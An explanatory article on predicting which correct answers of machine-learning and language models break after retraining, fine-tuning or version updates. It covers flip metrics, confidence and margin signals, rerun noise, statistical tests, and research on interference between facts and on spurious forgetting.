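# Predicting which correct model behaviors will fail after retraining

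## Correct answers that a model update breaks

Developers often retrain machine-learning models, train them further on new data, or replace them with newer versions. Each update changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. To judge an update, developers usually compare average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test questions. The average can rise even when the new model gets some questions wrong that the old model answered correctly. Such a question is called a negative flip, or flip for short. Researchers have studied how to make flips rarer, but have done less work on whether anyone can predict which correct answers an update will break.

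Qwen3 scored 3.1 percentage points higher than its predecessor, Qwen2.5, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, but failed 31 of the 1,196 problems that Qwen2.5 had solved. Qwen2.5 is a language model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2024. One of the 31 problems asks how much a dance teacher makes in a week if she teaches 5 classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. Qwen2.5 counted 25 weekday classes plus 8 on Saturday and correctly answered $7,425. Qwen3 counted only one class per weekday, got 13 classes instead of 33, and answered $2,925. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) attributes the error to reading comprehension, since Qwen3's arithmetic is sound.

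A flip from right to wrong can do more harm than an ordinary error because someone may have come to rely on the old answer. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) tested this with paid workers who sorted boxes on the advice of an AI that was right 80% of the time. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. Workers did better after the upgrade if it introduced no new kinds of error. But if the upgraded AI made mistakes on boxes where the old one had been reliable, they did worse than workers who got no upgrade, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

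### Counting flips

Each test item falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model answered it correctly before and after the update. The figures below are for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. Sheng and Lu report the number of correct answers before the update, the number of flips, and the gain in accuracy. The other cells can be calculated from these by subtraction, to within about one item.

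| | Correct after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | 880 | 365 (negative flips) | 1,245 |
| **Wrong before** | 428 (positive flips) | 1,327 | 1,755 |
| **Total** | 1,308 | 1,692 | 3,000 |

The update raised accuracy by 2.1 points, from 41.5% to 43.6%. It corrected 428 wrong answers and broke 365 correct ones, but the accuracy figures reflect only the net gain of 63. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared the same two model generations using ten sampled answers per question instead of one, and also found that the gain was the net result of larger changes in both directions.

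How bad 365 flips sounds depends on the denominator. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the negative flip rate as a share of all items, which here gives 365 / 3,000, or 12.2%. Sheng and Lu use the same name for the share of items that were correct before: 365 / 1,245, or 29.3%. A third measure, negative flip impact, comes from Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*. It is the share of the new model's errors that are flips, 365 / 1,692, or 21.6%. Simple products connect the three:

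flip rate over all items = old accuracy × flip rate over items correct before

flip rate over all items = new error rate × negative flip impact

Only items the old model answered correctly can flip, so the flip rate over all items can't exceed the old model's accuracy. This makes updates from a weak model look safer than they are. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Phi 1.5, a small language model from Microsoft, replaced Phi 1, only 2.0% of all GSM8K items flipped. But Phi 1 had solved only 3.4% of the items, so the update broke about 59% of its correct answers.

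For prediction, the natural denominator for the flip rate is the number of items the model answered correctly before the update. The rate is then the average chance that a behavior that works today will stop working, and a useful warning sign has to pick out behaviors whose chance is well above that average. Such behaviors are fragile with respect to a stated kind of update. Bansal and colleagues used the same denominator before the term "negative flip" existed. Their compatibility score is the share of previously correct answers that stay correct, which is one minus this flip rate.

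### Where the question came from

In 2018 Mariya Toneva and colleagues counted how often an image classifier forgets training examples within a single training run. Soon after, Bansal and colleagues studied what breaks between one finished model and the next in their work on trust, as did Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020). Srivastava and colleagues pointed out that software, like people, can depend on a model's old answers. For example, a fraud filter may look for misspelled company names that a text-recognition model read correctly before an update.

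Yan and colleagues, at Amazon, formulated the problem as it is now studied. They compared two image classifiers with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Replacing one with the other would therefore make about 5.2% of all answers go from right to wrong, and about as many go from wrong to right. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same problem in language classifiers, and Cai and colleagues found it in programs that parse sentences into trees or graphs.

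These groups mostly wanted to prevent flips. They usually trained the new model to imitate the old one, sometimes giving extra weight to examples the old model got right. Prediction was a side question. Srivastava and colleagues found that flips tend to be concentrated among low-confidence answers, with worrying exceptions among confident ones. Yan and colleagues plotted the estimated uncertainty of flipped images against that of all the others. The flipped images were more uncertain overall, but the two groups overlapped too much to separate. Six years later, Sheng and Lu made prediction the main subject.

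### Logits, probabilities, confidence and margin

Most attempts at prediction start from how sure the model is of its answer, and the model's own output supplies a number for this. Faced with a multiple-choice question, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and only the differences between logits matter. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If zᵢ is the logit of option i, then its probability is

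pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options. Suppose options A to D have logits 3.0, 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4, 1.6 and 0.4, which sum to 29.5, and dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. The model answers A, and its confidence, the probability it gives its own answer, is 0.68.

The margin is the correct answer's score minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer. If the top two answers are A, with a score of 3.0, and B, with 2.0, the margin is 1.0 when A is correct and −1.0 when B is correct, in which case the model is wrong. A negative flip on a multiple-choice item occurs when an update changes the margin from positive to negative, so a larger margin can shrink more before the answer flips.

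Confidence and margin usually move together, but not always. Suppose a question has ten options, and the correct one has a logit of 2.0 while the other nine have logits of 0. The margin is 2.0, twice that of the example above, but the confidence is only 0.45 because the nine incorrect options together hold more than half the probability.

A free-text answer has no short list of options. The model writes it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. Sheng and Lu, like many others, measure confidence as the mean of the logarithms of those probabilities. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have logarithms of −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, so the mean is −0.34. Values closer to zero mean more confidence. Taking the mean keeps a long answer from looking unsure merely because it is long, but it also dilutes the effect of the few tokens where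 a mistake occurs. Qwen3's mistake about the dance classes is in one count, and even if the tokens there had low probability, they would barely change the mean over the whole solution.

### Three kinds of update

The mildest update is a refit, in which developers train the same model again with another random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples) or with slightly different data. Xie and colleagues did this with BERT, a widely used language model, on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Changing only the seed moved accuracy by at most 0.3 points, but 3.6% of all items flipped. Srivastava and colleagues saw flips even in logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Between two runs on the same credit data, the new model misclassified 5.5% of the examples the old one had classified correctly.

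In fine-tuning, developers continue training a trained model on a smaller, narrower dataset. Training starts from the old weights, which reduces flips. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) report fewer flips when training on an enlarged dataset starts from the old model than when it starts from the pretrained model behind the old one. Some flips remain, as Yan and colleagues had already found with image classifiers.

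Replacing a model with a new version changes the most: the training data, often the architecture, and sometimes the set of tokens. Echterhoff and colleagues replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2, the next generation of Meta's language model, and trained both in the same way for HellaSwag, a benchmark on choosing the most likely continuation of a text. Accuracy changed by 0.17 points, but 10.3% of all items flipped.

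Updates to recent commercial models also break correct answers. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but got 5.7% of the judgments that 3.1 had made correctly wrong. Whether an update breaks a behavior can also depend on the prompt. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with human graders on one test set fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under a prompt that asks for a grade directly, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under one that works through a list of questions about the passage.

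A signal that predicts failures for one kind of update will probably not work for another. When a model is retrained on the same data, only chance differs, so the answers at risk should be those that training could have settled either way, and a small margin is a plausible sign of them. When the training data changes, what the model learns from the new examples can matter more than anything visible in the old model. Srivastava and colleagues retrained a character recognizer on five times as much data, in which the digit 0 was sometimes mislabeled with the letter o, or the reverse, and the letters i and l were sometimes mislabeled as each other. Overall accuracy rose from about 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. The evidence of this risk was in the new labels. A check of the old model's weak spots would probably have missed it, because that model read zeros well.

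Sheng and Lu's results show that how well confidence predicts flips can vary widely, even among updates that replace the model. They ranked the old model's correct MMLU-Pro answers from least to most confident and measured how well this ranking picked out the flips. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen non-flip, where 0.5 is chance. For Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 it was 0.81, which is quite good. For Llama 2 to Llama 3 it was 0.30, worse than chance, meaning that more confident answers were more likely to break. That estimate is rough because Llama 2 was much the weaker model and had few correct answers to rank. Still, an alarm tuned on the Qwen update would have tended to flag the answers that were less likely to break in the Llama one.

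### What measured today predicts failure tomorrow?

The task is to find something measurable today that predicts which correct behaviors will fail after the next update. This is easy to confuse with detecting answers that are already wrong. Of the 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions above, Qwen2.5 got 1,755 wrong, so only the other 1,245 answers could change from correct to wrong. A signal might be excellent at finding the 1,755 wrong answers and useless for predicting which of the 1,245 correct ones the update would break.

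In Sheng and Lu's tests, the new model's confidence usually predicted which correct answers would break better than the old model's did. This helps an engineer decide whether to release the new model, but the new model's confidence can't be measured before training starts.

Five candidate signals recur in the literature. The first is low confidence or a small margin, which suggests that a small change to the model could change the answer. The second is inconsistency, where the answer varies with the wording of the question, between samples or between refits, which suggests that the model never learned it reliably. The third is reliance on a shallow cue, a surface feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason for it. An update that disturbs the cue can also break the answer. The fourth is instability during training, since an example that the model learned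 late, or learned and forgot several times before retaining it, may be easier to forget again. The fifth is the content of the update, which is the only signal that requires information beyond the old model. It covers what the new examples teach and how closely that bears on the behavior at risk.

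## Telling real regressions from noise, and scoring a predictor

A language model can get a question right and then wrong with no update in between. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so a second try may give a different answer. If a model answers an item correctly with probability p, two independent tries come out right and then wrong with probability

p × (1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, 25%, when p is 0.5.

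Low consistency predicts flips from right to wrong even when the model has not been retrained. Suppose a model always answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and gets each of the other 100 right half the time. Its first run will contain about 950 correct answers. In a second run of the same model, about 25 of those answers will be wrong, all on the 100 unstable questions. A signal that only separates unstable questions from stable ones would predict these flips with an AUROC of about 0.99.

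Any test of a signal needs a rerun control, in which researchers run the old model again and treat the second run as an update. If the old model got an item right the first time, the new model gets it wrong with probability 1 − p_new, and the old model gets it wrong on a rerun with probability 1 − p_old. The difference, p_old − p_new, is the real fall in the chance of success. If a signal predicts the rerun flips as well as it predicts the update's flips, it may only be detecting unstable answers.

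### Rerunning an unchanged model

Many studies try to remove the randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to zero. The model then always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). Some noise remains because computers round numbers. Rounding means that (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of addition can depend on which other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, these small differences can change which one the model picks, and the rest of a long solution may then differ too.

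*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) measured this noise with a small Qwen3 model on 3,380 benchmark items. Restarting the model changed 1.38% of the graded outcomes, either from correct to incorrect or the reverse, and sending the same requests in a different order changed 1.72%. The model correctly answered 26 to one word problem in three runs. When Rane turned on a caching feature that should not affect the output, the model wrote the same text for almost half of the solution, then inserted one extra word and ended at 13. Software that makes the arithmetic for each request independent of the other requests removed all such differences but slowed the model by about 4%.

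The noise depends heavily on the task. Reordering requests changed about 0.4% of Rane's outcomes on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but about 6% on competition mathematics problems with long solutions. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-programming tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail across two runs of one model at temperature zero. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a scientific simulator, reports that GPT-5.1 with tools gave both right and wrong answers to 118 of 200 questions over four runs.

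The amount of noise also depends on the model, so an estimate from one model is a poor guide to another. Between two runs in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), none of Gemini 3.7 Flash's outcomes changed, but 10.9% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's did. Even compressed copies of one model can differ. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) restarted three versions of a model and saw no changed records at full precision, 5 with 8-bit numbers and 20 with 4-bit numbers.

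One rerun isn't enough either. Rane's three restarts gave three pairs of runs, which differed on 25 to 62 items. A release test that used the smallest of these differences as its measure of noise rejected an unchanged model, so Rane recommends at least three runs.

The same experiment shows that a signal can score well even when there are no real regressions to predict. Rane measured the gap between the two most likely tokens at each step and used the 10th percentile of those gaps as the margin for the whole answer. A small margin predicted flips caused by restarts and reordering with an AUROC of 0.89. Sheng and Lu got a lower AUROC, 0.81, from low confidence when Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5. The two numbers come from different tasks and aren't directly comparable, but an AUROC in the 0.8s doesn't by itself show that a signal is related to the update.

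Still, rerun noise can't explain most flips in updates that replace a model. The 29% of correct MMLU-Pro answers that broke in the Qwen update is far above anything Rane saw on multiple-choice questions. An older study, *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024), found that 63.8% of regressions were on inputs where 20 sampled answers had all agreed. It tested GPT-3.5-era models that labeled comments as toxic or not.

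### Correcting for lucky guesses

On multiple-choice questions, some flips are lucky guesses that didn't repeat. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many from the two accuracy figures alone, without any reruns. They assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. One guess in k is then right and the others are wrong, so there is one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong answers. If accuracy is a, lucky guesses make up this share of all items:

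lucky guesses = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

A lucky guess becomes a flip if the updated model gets the item wrong. Harmon and colleagues treat the two events as independent and multiply by the new error rate:

chance flips = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

They subtract this from the observed flip rate over all items to get chance-adjusted forgetting, and replace any negative result with zero.

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%. If no wrong answer became right, 10% of the items flipped. Lucky guesses made up 0.20 / 3, or 6.7%, of the items before the update, and 30% of those would go wrong afterward, which makes 2 points. Chance-adjusted forgetting is therefore 8 points. (The paper's own illustration uses the same accuracies and gives about 6, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

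The correction may well be too small. It assumes that a lucky guess has the same 30% chance of failing as any other item, but a question that the old model had to guess is probably hard for the new one too. If the new model has to guess all of those questions again, three quarters of the lucky guesses will fail, and the chance part rises from 2 points to 5. If the new model instead repeats the old guesses, there will be no chance flips and the correction will be too large. In either case, the formula estimates only how many flips were due to chance, not which ones, so it can't correct the item-by-item labels that a predictor needs.

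Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, on 12 benchmarks. They found less forgetting than earlier research on sequential training had led them to expect:

- Continued training of a general model on large amounts of code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting and few gains elsewhere.
- Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, also caused low to moderate forgetting, with peaks in questions on culture and general knowledge. It brought clear gains in mathematics.
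- Training on worked reasoning caused about as much forgetting as instruction tuning when it started from a base model, with larger gains. Small reasoning datasets changed already instruction-tuned models little, while large ones had mixed effects.

Larger models generally forgot less. Averaging the weights of the old and new models did not reliably help.

Some of the measured forgetting was a change in answer format. Some models trained on code answered multiple-choice questions with a number instead of the option's letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. This is a real failure for software that reads the output automatically, but it is weak evidence that the model has lost the ability to find the right answer.

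### Several answers per question

A more direct way to separate change from noise is to ask each question many times before and after the update. Cacioli did this with 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, taking ten sampled answers from each model, for the updates from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. To decide which differences were real, Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where it serves to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the test's measurement error:

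index = (p_new − p_old) / S

Here p is the share of the ten answers that were correct, and S is the measurement error of the difference. Cacioli computed an error for each model, SD × √(1 − r), where SD is the standard deviation of p across questions and r measures how well scores from the two halves of the answers agree. S is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For Llama, S was 0.085, so p had to change by more than 0.167, which means at least two answers in ten.

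By this standard, 28% of the questions changed in the Qwen update, 306 for the better and 254 for the worse. For Llama, the paper gives two totals for changed questions, 426 and 591, that can't both be right. Its comparison with greedy answers uses 425 changed questions out of 1,997. Comparing one greedy answer from each model missed 179 of those 425 changes (42%). It also flagged 329 questions as changed, of which 83 (25%) showed no reliable change. The abstract reports this as falsely flagging 25% of unchanged questions, but the correct figure is about 5%.

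The index counts some noise as reliable change. It uses one value of S for every question, and the many questions that a model always gets right or always wrong make that value small. But noise is greatest for questions near p = 0.5. Even if the model's chance of answering such a question correctly doesn't change, two sets of ten answers will differ by two or more correct answers about half the time, which is enough to count as reliable change.

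Cacioli also found that most questions with high accuracy before the update deteriorated. Among Llama questions with at least eight correct answers out of ten, 105 of 187 got worse and none improved. This partly follows from the method. A question at ten out of ten can only go down, and one at nine can't rise far enough to count. Cacioli also dropped every question that both models answered perfectly, so a question that started at ten out of ten stayed in the analysis only if it fell. Llama 3 answered 524 questions perfectly, and at most 187 of them can be in the group, so at least 337 are missing. Including them lowers the share that deteriorated from 56% to about 20% or less. Some perfect scores are also due to luck, since a question with a true p of 0.8 gets ten out of ten about one time in nine and will probably score lower next time even if the model stays the same.

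Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used a stricter test on recent commercial models. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably regressed if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant given that question's own counts, after correcting for testing many questions. When they shuffled the version labels, the procedure almost never found a change. With the true labels, 4.4% to 8.3% of questions regressed reliably even on benchmarks where the average rose.

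Xu and Wu then drew one answer per model at random, to imitate an ordinary evaluation. Across all their comparisons, 175 items went from right to wrong in the single answers. Of these, 87 had reliably regressed, 54 were inconclusive, 26 had hardly changed, and 8 had reliably improved. The single answers also missed more than half of the 202 reliable regressions. Training or scoring a predictor on single answers therefore means using labels that are often wrong.

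### Has the model as a whole become worse?

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) addresses the simpler question of whether an update made the model worse overall, using a version of McNemar's test. The test uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't show which model is better. If the models are equally good, each of these items is as likely to be a loss as a gain for the updated model. The test computes the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as bad as the observed one.

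In one experiment, researchers stored part of Llama 3.1's working memory in 8-bit numbers and tested the model on 25,282 questions. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points and 9.0% of the outcomes changed, about 1,240 for the worse and 1,040 for the better. If changes in either direction were equally likely, those for the worse would outnumber those for the better by this much about once in 60,000 tries. Another compressed version changed 8.7% of outcomes with no loss of accuracy, so the number of changes alone doesn't show that a model has become worse.

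Comparing the models question by question also makes the test more sensitive, because both face the same easy and hard questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' overall scores from one run each must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers lowers this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

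A paired test can't protect individual behaviors, though, because repairs offset flips in it just as they do in the average.

### Scoring a predictor

Once the flips are known, researchers can score a signal by how well it ranked the behaviors that flipped above those that didn't. The AUROC summarizes the whole ranking, but an engineer who can check only some behaviors needs precision, the share of flagged behaviors that flip, and recall, the share of flips that the signal flagged. Precision depends strongly on the base rate, the share of correct behaviors that flip.

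Suppose a model has 10,000 correct behaviors, an update breaks 5% of them, and a signal predicts these flips with an AUROC of 0.8. If the signal's scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation among the 500 flips and the 9,500 non-flips, the two means are 1.19 standard deviations apart. To flag the riskiest 10% of behaviors, the engineer sets the cut-off 1.385 standard deviations above the non-flip mean. This flags 42% of the flips and 8.3% of the non-flips, or about 211 flips and 789 false alarms. Precision is 21%, and the signal misses 289 flips. Checking 1,000 behaviors at random would have found about 50 flips.

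The same signal looks very different at other base rates:

| Share of behaviors that flip | Flips | Flips among the 1,000 flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 46 | 5% | 46% |
| 5% | 500 | 211 | 21% | 42% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 771 | 77% | 26% |

Real results can come close to this. When Qwen2.5 replaced Qwen2, Sheng and Lu flagged the 10% of GSM8K problems on which the new model was least confident. These included 40% of the flips, and the AUROC was 0.76.

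The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of score. Sheng and Lu first tested the new model's confidence only on MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, and got AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85 for five updates. On all questions, the AUROCs fell to 0.59 to 0.63, because many low-confidence answers were already wrong before the update and so counted as false alarms.

Noise in the labels can also raise a predictor's score. If some flips are noise and the rest are real regressions, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the two groups, weighted by the number of flips in each. Suppose half the flips are noise, and a signal scores 0.9 on those but only 0.6 on the real regressions. The overall AUROC is 0.75, which looks respectable even though the signal is a weak predictor of what the update breaks. Collecting repeated answers to the same question can separate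 the two groups. To justify the extra computation, a more elaborate signal should also outperform plain confidence, which takes almost no compute.

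## Why a correct answer flips

An update changes the scores of all the possible answers to a question. A correct answer flips when a rival answer gains on it by more than the margin, which is the correct answer's lead over that rival before the update. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1.0, and the update lowers its score by 0.3 and raises the rival's by 0.5. The rival has gained 0.8, so the correct answer still leads by 0.2.

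The rival's gain has a systematic part and a random part. The systematic part comes from what the update teaches, and would be about the same if the developers ran the update again. The random part comes from things like the seed and the order of the examples. Call the mean of the gain m and its standard deviation s. If the random part follows a normal distribution, then for a single rival

chance of a flip = Φ((m − margin) / s)

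where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table gives the result for s = 0.5.

| | No systematic push (m = 0) | Push of 1.2 toward the rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Margin 1.0** | 2% | 66% |
| **Margin 0.2** | 34% | 98% |

Without a push, the item with the small margin is about 15 times as likely to flip as the one with the large margin, so the margin is a good warning sign. It also ranks the two items correctly if both receive the push. But an update may push some items much harder than others. If only the large-margin item receives the push, its chance of flipping is 66%, against 34% for the other, so margin ranks them in the wrong order. Margin alone therefore predicts well only when the movement is mostly random or much the same for every item, which is nearly the case for a refit on the same data. For fine-tuning on new material, a forecaster also needs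 to estimate m for each item, which requires knowing how training on one example changes the answer to another.

### How learning one example moves another

A model uses the same weights for every question, so a change that corrects one answer can alter others. In each training step, every weight moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the training example. The effect on a second question depends on how sensitive its scores are to those same weights. If x is the training example and x′ the second question, the change in the second question's logits is approximately

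Δz(x′) ≈ −η K(x′, x) (p(x) − y)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The last factor is the model's error on the training example. In it, p(x) lists the probabilities the model gave the possible answers, and y has a 1 for the correct answer and a 0 for each of the others. K, the kernel, measures how much the two questions depend on the same weights. For each pair of logits, one from each question, it multiplies their sensitivities to each weight and adds up the products over all the weights. If these sums are close to zero, training on x barely changes the logits for x′. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on chatbots that refuse harmless requests, uses an equivalent formula for log-probabilities, which Ren and Sutherland published in 2024.

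The formula is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate only for small steps. Over a longer update, both the errors and the kernel can change. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the kernel stays fairly stable throughout training in an example with handwritten digits. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested the approximation on 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often follows it when the input includes a meaningful prompt, although the theory behind this covers only the early part of training.

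*What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) reports one such transfer. FLAN-T5, a language model from Google, had correctly judged that "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" are duplicates. The researchers then trained it on a single public relations question, which asked it to pick the one activity out of four that is not a kind of research that can be used for evaluation. The model had chosen "media release", and they trained it to give the benchmark's answer, "behavior study". (The benchmark's answer looks wrong, since a media release isn't research, but that doesn't matter here.) After this training, the model called the two questions about losing weight "not duplicates".

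The scores of the first word of the answer show what happened:

| First word | Public relations question | Weight-loss question |
|---|---|---|
| "duplicates" | −6.24 → −10.02 (fell by 3.78) | −2.23 → −2.63 (fell by 0.40) |
| "not" | −6.05 → −9.43 (fell by 3.38) | −2.30 → −2.56 (fell by 0.26) |

Neither word was a realistic answer to the public relations question, so their large falls made no difference there. But roughly a tenth of each fall carried over to the weight-loss question. "Duplicates" had led "not" by 0.07 on that question, but it lost 0.14 relative to "not" and ended up 0.07 behind.

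The small margin made this answer vulnerable, but it would have stayed correct if the two words' scores had fallen by the same amount. The two questions have no apparent connection in meaning. The kernel would reveal a connection, but calculating it for a whole language model takes a great deal of computation, so Jin and Ren trained forecasters that need less. A later section describes them.

### How new facts interfere with old ones

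A real update contains thousands of examples, and each pushes a little on every old answer. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) theorize how these pushes add up when a model learns new facts. They treat the model's store of facts as an associative memory. The model represents each subject, such as Milan, internally as a list of d numbers called a key, and the memory links that key to an answer, such as Italy.

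Suppose the model learns that Bergadena, an invented town, is in Greece. Training raises the score of Greece for Bergadena, but also for every other subject in proportion to the overlap between its key and Bergadena's. Milan's key is similar, so Greece gains on Italy there too. Other new facts push other countries up or down. Much of this cancels out, and what remains is a fluctuation that the old fact's margin has to withstand:

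chance of forgetting ≈ g(margin / (η √(S / d)))

Here g is a decreasing function, and S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old fact's key and each new fact's key. The denominator corresponds to s in the flip formula. It differs from one old fact to another, so two facts with the same margin can have very different risks. If the number of new facts quadruples and their average squared overlap stays the same, the denominator doubles, and an old fact needs twice the margin to be equally safe.

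A fuller version of the formula also subtracts a systematic push from the margin, as the flip formula does. Kaplan and colleagues leave it out of the short version because it stays bounded however many facts the model learns, and fades as the model learns them. They use the formula only to rank risks, since its exact shape rests on a heuristic step. (A later section covers formal bounds.)

Their experiments support the part about overlap. They taught a small version of Qwen2.5 the countries of up to a million invented places. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others were random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million realistic names, its accuracy on real places it had known well fell by 39 percentage points from its peak. With codes, it never fell by more than 4 points. If the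 model had just run out of capacity, the codes should have caused a similar drop.

The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with pieces of code. Before training, they measured how similar each kind's keys were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means two keys point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts using each kind of name.

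| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities before training | Fall in accuracy on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The order of the damage could thus be predicted, but only with both the old model and the new data. These experiments provide little evidence about the margin, because the model had answered all the old facts correctly in each of 20 trial runs. Even facts answered this consistently were damaged. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on a mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown real facts, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. When they trained it on the known facts alone, accuracy ended at 96%.

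### Hidden answers and erased ones

A model can stop giving an answer without losing the knowledge behind it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then continued training it with questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

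To check whether the model still had the old facts, the researchers took it at various points in training, trained it briefly on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. It answered nearly all of them correctly just after the collapse, and 96% at the end of training on the new people. The brief training had not included the tested questions, so the facts must have survived. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, and think the model had lost its ability to apply its knowledge to the task.

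Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, saw a similar collapse but explained it differently. Their models' recall of old biographies also dropped within a few hundred steps of training on new people, before the models had learned much about those people. The models' attention patterns, which determine which earlier words they draw on, hardly changed, and a tiny network with no attention behaved in much the same way. The researchers concluded that training on the new facts had corrupted the stored ones. Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, limited the final damage but did not prevent the initial drop.

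A later paper co-authored by Zucchet, *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), shows how such a collapse can leave most of the facts in place. The researchers randomly split the possible answers to each question, such as all the cities where someone might work, into two halves. They trained a model on two groups of 2,000 invented people, with group A's answers drawn from the first half and group B's from the second. Once the model recalled every answer perfectly, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half.

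Recall of group A fell to 12%. It partly recovered, although training never included anyone in group A again, and then slowly declined. Recall fell because the answers in the second half had all risen together and overtaken the correct ones, not because the model had confused one person's city with another's. At the lowest point, the correct answer still ranked first within its own half for 86% of group A's facts.

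The collapse happens because the new people's answers all come from the second half. At first, the model spreads its guesses for these people over both halves, so every correction moves probability toward the second half. Training adds this shared correction to the internal representations of both old and new facts because their keys are similar. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores from each old fact, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. There was also no collapse when the new people's answers came from both halves.

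The recovery comes from normalization, a step in the network that rescales every representation to a fixed length, so a large shared shift shrinks the part specific to each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the shift interferes with those too, so further training reverses it and many old answers return. Training doesn't reverse the small changes specific to each old fact, which accumulate and cause the slow decline.

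Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained language model. The model initially recalled 87% of 422 real facts. They then fine-tuned it on facts about invented people, with answers that did not appear among the real facts. After 80 steps, it recalled 28% of the real facts and had learned 3% of the new ones. When the researchers removed the strongest direction of change from each weight matrix's update, recall of the real facts rose to 77%. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

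When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts did not recover on its own. It was 55% after 400 steps, but the same edit raised it to 79%. The edit made the model forget some of the new facts, but it still recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it knew as many new ones. This result comes from only one pretrained model, but in that model, most of the forgotten facts were still stored and the model could not access them.

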